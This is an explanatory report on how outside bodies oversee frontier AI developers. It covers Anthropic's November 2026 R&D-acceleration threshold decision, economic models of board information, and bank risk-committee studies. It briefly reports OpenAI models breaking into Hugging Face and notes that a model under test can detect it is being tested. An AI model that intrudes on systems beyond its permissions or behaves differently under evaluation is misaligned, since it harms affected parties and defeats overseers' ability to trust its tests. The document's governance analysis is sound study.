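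METR put AI's share of the increase at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for computing time, and all ten may fail. Anthropic had clarified this distinction between individual speed and overall research progress in version 3.1, and a director who missed it could easily be alarmed or reassured by the wrong number.

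Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. He is one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, so he has a large financial interest in keeping its methods secret. Even so, if AI research is becoming dangerously fast, there is a real case against publishing instructions for speeding it up.

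### The threshold decision of November 2026

Anthropic changed its position while it was preparing to sell shares. In its prospectus of 26 October, the company said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. On 10 November it said in another amendment that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

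The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic act on progress it either observes or expects. That rule is sensible because if the company waited for benchmark results to confirm the trend, the research behind those results would already be finished.

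It also makes the decision hard to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of the decision from a document written for investors.

METR's findings may have pushed Anthropic towards the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by its own definition. But three days before METR published, Anthropic had warned investors that it was close to it. Anthropic may have been responding to what METR had told it privately, to its own data, or to its lawyers, since a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it doesn't tell investors something important.

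The board's role is mostly unknown. The policy doesn't require directors to approve a finding that Anthropic has met a threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to apply the policy, so McCandlish and Dario Amodei probably made the decision.

US law requires most of a company's directors to sign its prospectus and makes directors liable for serious errors in it, so they had a personal reason to ask whether the new sentence was true. But directors often authorize someone in advance to sign amendments for them, so their signatures wouldn't show that any of them had examined the forecasts. The board's safety and risk committee has published nothing about the decision.

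Even less is known about the Trust. Under the policy, the trustees should have received the private version of the August report, which included the admission that the factor might exceed two. They could have asked Anthropic to correct the public wording or called in a reviewer. One of the four trustees, Christopher Stubbs, had been in post for less than three weeks when Anthropic announced its decision. Anthropic has said that the trustees advise it on critical decisions about risk. This was surely one, but nobody has disclosed whether Anthropic asked for their advice.

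The decision gives the trustees more influence over what happens next. Anthropic must arrange an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold and leaves out information an outside safety researcher would consider important, and the Trust can declare on its own that a report meets this description. For this stage, Anthropic also plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems.

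When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still in force. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

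## Does research show that membership changes what an oversight body does?

Research gives good reasons to expect that membership matters, but only weak evidence of how much. Economists have modelled what happens when a board relies on the managers it oversees for information, and have measured whether banks became safer after their boards set up risk committees. Very little of this work concerns AI companies.

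### The right to decide and real control

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A board can have formal authority while management has real authority.

Their model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as a chief executive. The two can choose one of several projects, which all look alike at first, or do nothing.

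1. Both sides try to find out what the projects would really do. The board succeeds with probability E and the chief executive with probability e.
2. If the board succeeds, it picks the project it likes best, whatever the chief executive recommends.
3. If only the chief executive succeeds, the board approves the chief executive's favourite. It can't tell whether a better project exists, and choosing one blindly could be disastrous.
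4. If neither succeeds, they do nothing.

The board's expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of its own effort, is E × B + (1 − E) × e × a × B. Here B is the value to the board of its favourite project, and a is the fraction of that value it can expect from the chief executive's favourite. The fraction a is higher when the two sides' aims are closer.

Suppose the board learns the truth 20% of the time and the chief executive 90% of the time. The board then makes the real decision in 20% of cases and the chief executive in 72% (0.8 × 0.9), although the board could have voted no every time. An uninformed board approves the proposal because that is the best it can do, not because its members are lazy or captured.

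Overload and urgency make the problem worse. Overseers with too many decisions to make learn less about each one. When a product will soon be obsolete, each week of delay is a greater loss, so the overseer investigates more briefly and is more likely to approve it. AI developers replace their models within months, so their directors face this pressure more than most.

The number of overseers also matters, though its effect is less obvious. Suppose each member of a body has a 20% chance of spotting a flaw in a long report, independently of the others. At least one of five members will catch it 67% of the time, compared with 49% for three members. This is one way to think about the empty seats on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Aghion and Tirole pointed out that people who share a task may each leave the work to the others, and in some versions of their model, adding overseers reduces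 oversight. Three members who all read the report could therefore do better than five who rely on each other to read it.

The model also has an exception that matters for safety. If one of the projects would do real harm and staff can prove which one it is, an uninformed board can refuse every project until staff have ruled that one out. Zico Kolter's testimony that his committee's requests for data had delayed some OpenAI models fits this pattern. A reviewer who doesn't yet understand an AI model can still insist on evidence, as long as doing nothing is an acceptable outcome.

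### Why an independent board may hear less

In the first model, how much the board learns depends mainly on its own effort. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) asked what happens when the chief executive controls the information.

In the model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive. Shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something important about the company's options and decides whether to tell the directors. Next, the board decides how hard to monitor. If its monitoring succeeds, the board chooses the project. Otherwise the chief executive chooses, after hearing the board's advice.

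Telling the board brings better advice. It also makes the directors more likely to step in, and the chief executive dislikes losing control. Adams and Ferreira showed that the chief executive will share the information only if

V ≥ I × s × (b − s)

V is the value of the better advice, I is the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1, s is the uncertainty that remains after the advice, and b is how much the chief executive values control. I × s is the extra chance that an informed board will take over the decision. When b is larger than s, the right-hand side grows as the board becomes more independent, so the chief executive tells the board everything up to some level of independence and nothing beyond that level.

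The sharp cut-off comes from the mathematics, since real executives can share some information with a board and withhold the rest. The general tendency is more believable. Aghion and Tirole similarly found that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's will keep quiet, because an informed boss is more likely to overrule the subordinate's proposal.

In the model, a fully independent board is best for shareholders if the chief executive cares little about control. It can also be best if the directors are likely enough to learn the facts without the chief executive's help. In other cases, shareholders do better with a friendlier board, which monitors the chief executive less but is better informed.

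Another solution is to have one board advise managers and another supervise them, as some European companies do. The chief executive can then confide in the advisers without giving the supervisors more reason to interfere, so Adams and Ferreira concluded that the supervisory board should be fully independent. However, a chief executive who values control will tell the supervisors nothing, so they will know only what they find out for themselves.

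OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee only partly fits this description. Three of its five members also sit on the board of the business, where they presumably advise Sam Altman. Kolter and Paul Christiano fit it better because they only observe that board. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its board, but the company consults them on its safety policy, so they too both advise and oversee it.

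### An invented example

Based on the two models, one way to compare oversight bodies is to estimate the chance that each would block a bad revision of a safety policy. Suppose a body blocks the revision only if it understands the problem and is willing to act on it. The chance that it blocks the revision is then the chance that it understands the problem multiplied by the chance that it is willing to act. The numbers below are invented.

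| Body | Chance it is informed | Chance it will act if informed | Chance it blocks the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly insiders | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Mostly outsiders | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Outsiders whom management tells little | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Outsiders with good sources of their own | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The outsiders do better than the insiders even though they know less. They lose this advantage once their chance of being informed falls below about 0.34 (0.24 ÷ 0.7). OpenAI's committee probably moved from something like the first row towards one of the others when Altman and the staff members left in 2024, but nobody outside the company can say which.

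The last row shows the largest gain, which comes from better information without any change in membership. A company that wants strong review should therefore consider how its outside members get information as well as who they are.

### Did risk committees make banks safer?

Banks provide the closest thing to an experiment. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Dodd-Frank Act required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors. Banks with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer.

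Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, used this law to test whether such committees affect bank risk. They compared banks that had to create a committee with large banks that already had one, before and after the change. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with similar banks just below it. Their data covered 2005 to 2018, and they measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

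*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), the economists' own summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that they found no effect. They ran 120 versions of the analysis. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, about what chance alone might produce, and significantly higher in 14%, with no clear difference in the other 83%.

An earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), found strong evidence that bank risk fell in the years after the law passed. Banks also paid more attention to risk, but Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* reports that this had nothing to do with the required committees and risk officers, so looking only at what happened after the law passed would have given the wrong answer about their effect.

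*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2022) looked at banks that had set up risk committees voluntarily. In 2006, 34 of the 95 US banks above the $10 billion threshold had one. During the crisis these banks performed no better than the rest, and their share prices were slightly more volatile after adjustment for size, capital and other differences.

The economists didn't conclude that the committees were useless. A bank earns money by taking risks, and directors who trust their figures may sensibly decide to take more. The economists also interviewed 14 risk committee chairs, who considered direct access to their banks' risk managers important. At large banks, the committees handled more material than a full board could have examined.

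Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) found more encouraging results in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a study of 72 bank holding companies that held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each company on how strong and independent its risk management was and how well its directors oversaw it. Companies with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller losses on their worst trading days.

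These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Dodd-Frank study looked at whether a bank had a committee, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much influence risk managers had across the organization. Their index also included whether the directors responsible for risk had an expert among them and how active those directors were. A bank can set up a committee to satisfy the law without giving its risk managers real power.

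But the encouraging study is weaker evidence of cause. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire powerful risk managers, in which case its caution, not the managers, explains the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation, since banks that took the heaviest losses in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk management in the following decade. After using several statistical methods to separate the two explanations, they concluded that caution couldn't account for the whole result, though they admitted that the two are very hard to tell apart.

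Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach describe a general difficulty in research on boards. Companies choose directors partly in response to the problems they face, so a board's membership and its behaviour influence each other. OpenAI appointed Christiano seven weeks after discovering that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A researcher who found that boards with AI safety experts had more safety incidents might blame the experts for problems that had led companies to recruit them.

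### Expertise and turnover

There is less evidence on individual members. Adams and Ferreira discuss a 2004 study by DeFond, Hann and Hu of how share prices moved when companies appointed new members to their audit committees, which oversee the accounts. Prices rose when the new member was an expert in accounting, but appointing other financial experts or people with no financial expertise made no difference.

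A rise in the share price reflects what investors expected the new member to do, which may differ from what the member did. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an audit committee's main task is to check accounts. If the same holds for AI, a director who knows how safety tests can mislead would add more to the review of a safety policy than an equally distinguished expert in another field.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more independent directors from the financial industry tended to have weaker risk management departments. Experienced directors may have done some of the work themselves, or their presence may have made a strong department seem less necessary. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating one well-known safety researcher on its board as a replacement for staff who can question a release.

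Specialized committees may also have drawbacks. Stulz and colleagues cite a 2021 study that concluded that giving committees formal authority can harm communication and decisions on the full board. They also cite a 2011 study in which companies with more independent directors on their monitoring committees made worse acquisitions and innovated less. The 2011 findings would worry shareholders more than safety advocates, since a safety committee sometimes exists to slow innovation.

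None of these studies tested what happens when a director leaves or a seat stays empty. The closest measure is the share of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office, which economists use as a sign that the board may be loyal to the chief executive. Stulz and colleagues expected banks with many such directors to avoid having risk committees, but found no evidence that they did.

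This measure works badly for AI companies anyway. At OpenAI, D'Angelo is the only committee member who joined the board before Altman became chief executive. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei has been chief executive from the start, so every director would count as his ally, including those the Trust chose.

### Proposals for AI companies

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out the choices a company faces when it creates a body to reduce the risks from its AI. They had no large set of such bodies to compare, so most of their advice rests on argument and a few cases.

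The cases show that membership can decide whether a body survives. Google closed an AI advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the people it had picked. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations were a strong public protest, but they also effectively ended the board. Axon later set up a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

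Schuett and colleagues recommend that an oversight body choose its own new members, as Anthropic's trustees do, because a company that controls appointments can gradually change the body's direction. They also recommend that companies be able to remove a member only for a special reason, such as breaking the body's rules, and never because of how the member decided a case.

They also warn against relying on management for information. Even an honest company may emphasize the wrong things, and a less honest one can hide a problem in a long document. The body should compare what it hears from managers, employees and outside auditors. This takes time and money, which vary widely among existing bodies. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, had a budget of $20 million a year. Axon's old board held two official meetings a year.

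If an oversight body's quorum is too high, vacancies and absences may stop it from acting. When management can proceed without the body's approval, failing to vote has the same effect as approving.

In a newer study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the promises in 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

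| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance overall (median of the 12 companies: 20%) | 35% | 49% |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% |
| People whose job is to challenge management | 50% | 25% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% |
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic has since disclosed that it has a board committee, so its low score on that measure is out of date. A more basic limitation, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that they scored written promises. OpenAI's committee would still have received 90% if someone who had never studied AI had chaired it instead of Kolter. The study can show whether a company has set up an oversight body, but it can't measure how the members affect what that body does.

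### How far this applies to safety frameworks

Information matters at least as much in overseeing AI as in overseeing other industries. An outside director of a bank can compare its audited accounts with a competitor's, but a director reviewing an unreleased AI model depends on tests that the company's own staff designed and ran, sometimes on a model that can detect that it is being tested. Adams and Ferreira concluded that making boards more independent won't be enough to improve oversight unless they also get better access to information, and that seems right for AI developers too.

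The results from banks apply less well because share prices and bad loans mostly measure danger to the bank and its investors, whereas safety frameworks are about harm to everyone else. A bank's risk committee may be doing its job when it lets the bank take more risk for more profit, but OpenAI's directors must disregard shareholders' interests when they decide safety questions. The catastrophes that AI safety policies cover are also too rare for any study to compare how often they happen at companies with good and bad committees.

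Banks also have government supervisors who examine them regularly. The chairs whom Stulz and colleagues interviewed spent a lot of time on regulators' concerns, and many dealt with regulators directly. No government supervises AI developers as closely. Their committees might matter more than a bank's because there is less outside supervision to catch what they miss, or they might achieve less because nobody outside the company can insist that management listen to them.

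In the bank studies, risk fell after the Dodd-Frank Act, but the new committees weren't the reason. Timing could be misleading at OpenAI too. It took expensive precautions in the summer of 2026, when its committee was more experienced than ever, but it had also just suffered a serious security breach. With only two companies to compare, and several things changing at once in each, no statistical method can separate these causes.

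A more practical approach is to look for signs of real authority inside each company. Aghion and Tirole suggested counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, adjusted for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. Kolter's figure of two formal requests for a delay is a rare example of such a count. Anthropic has published nothing comparable about its board or trustees.
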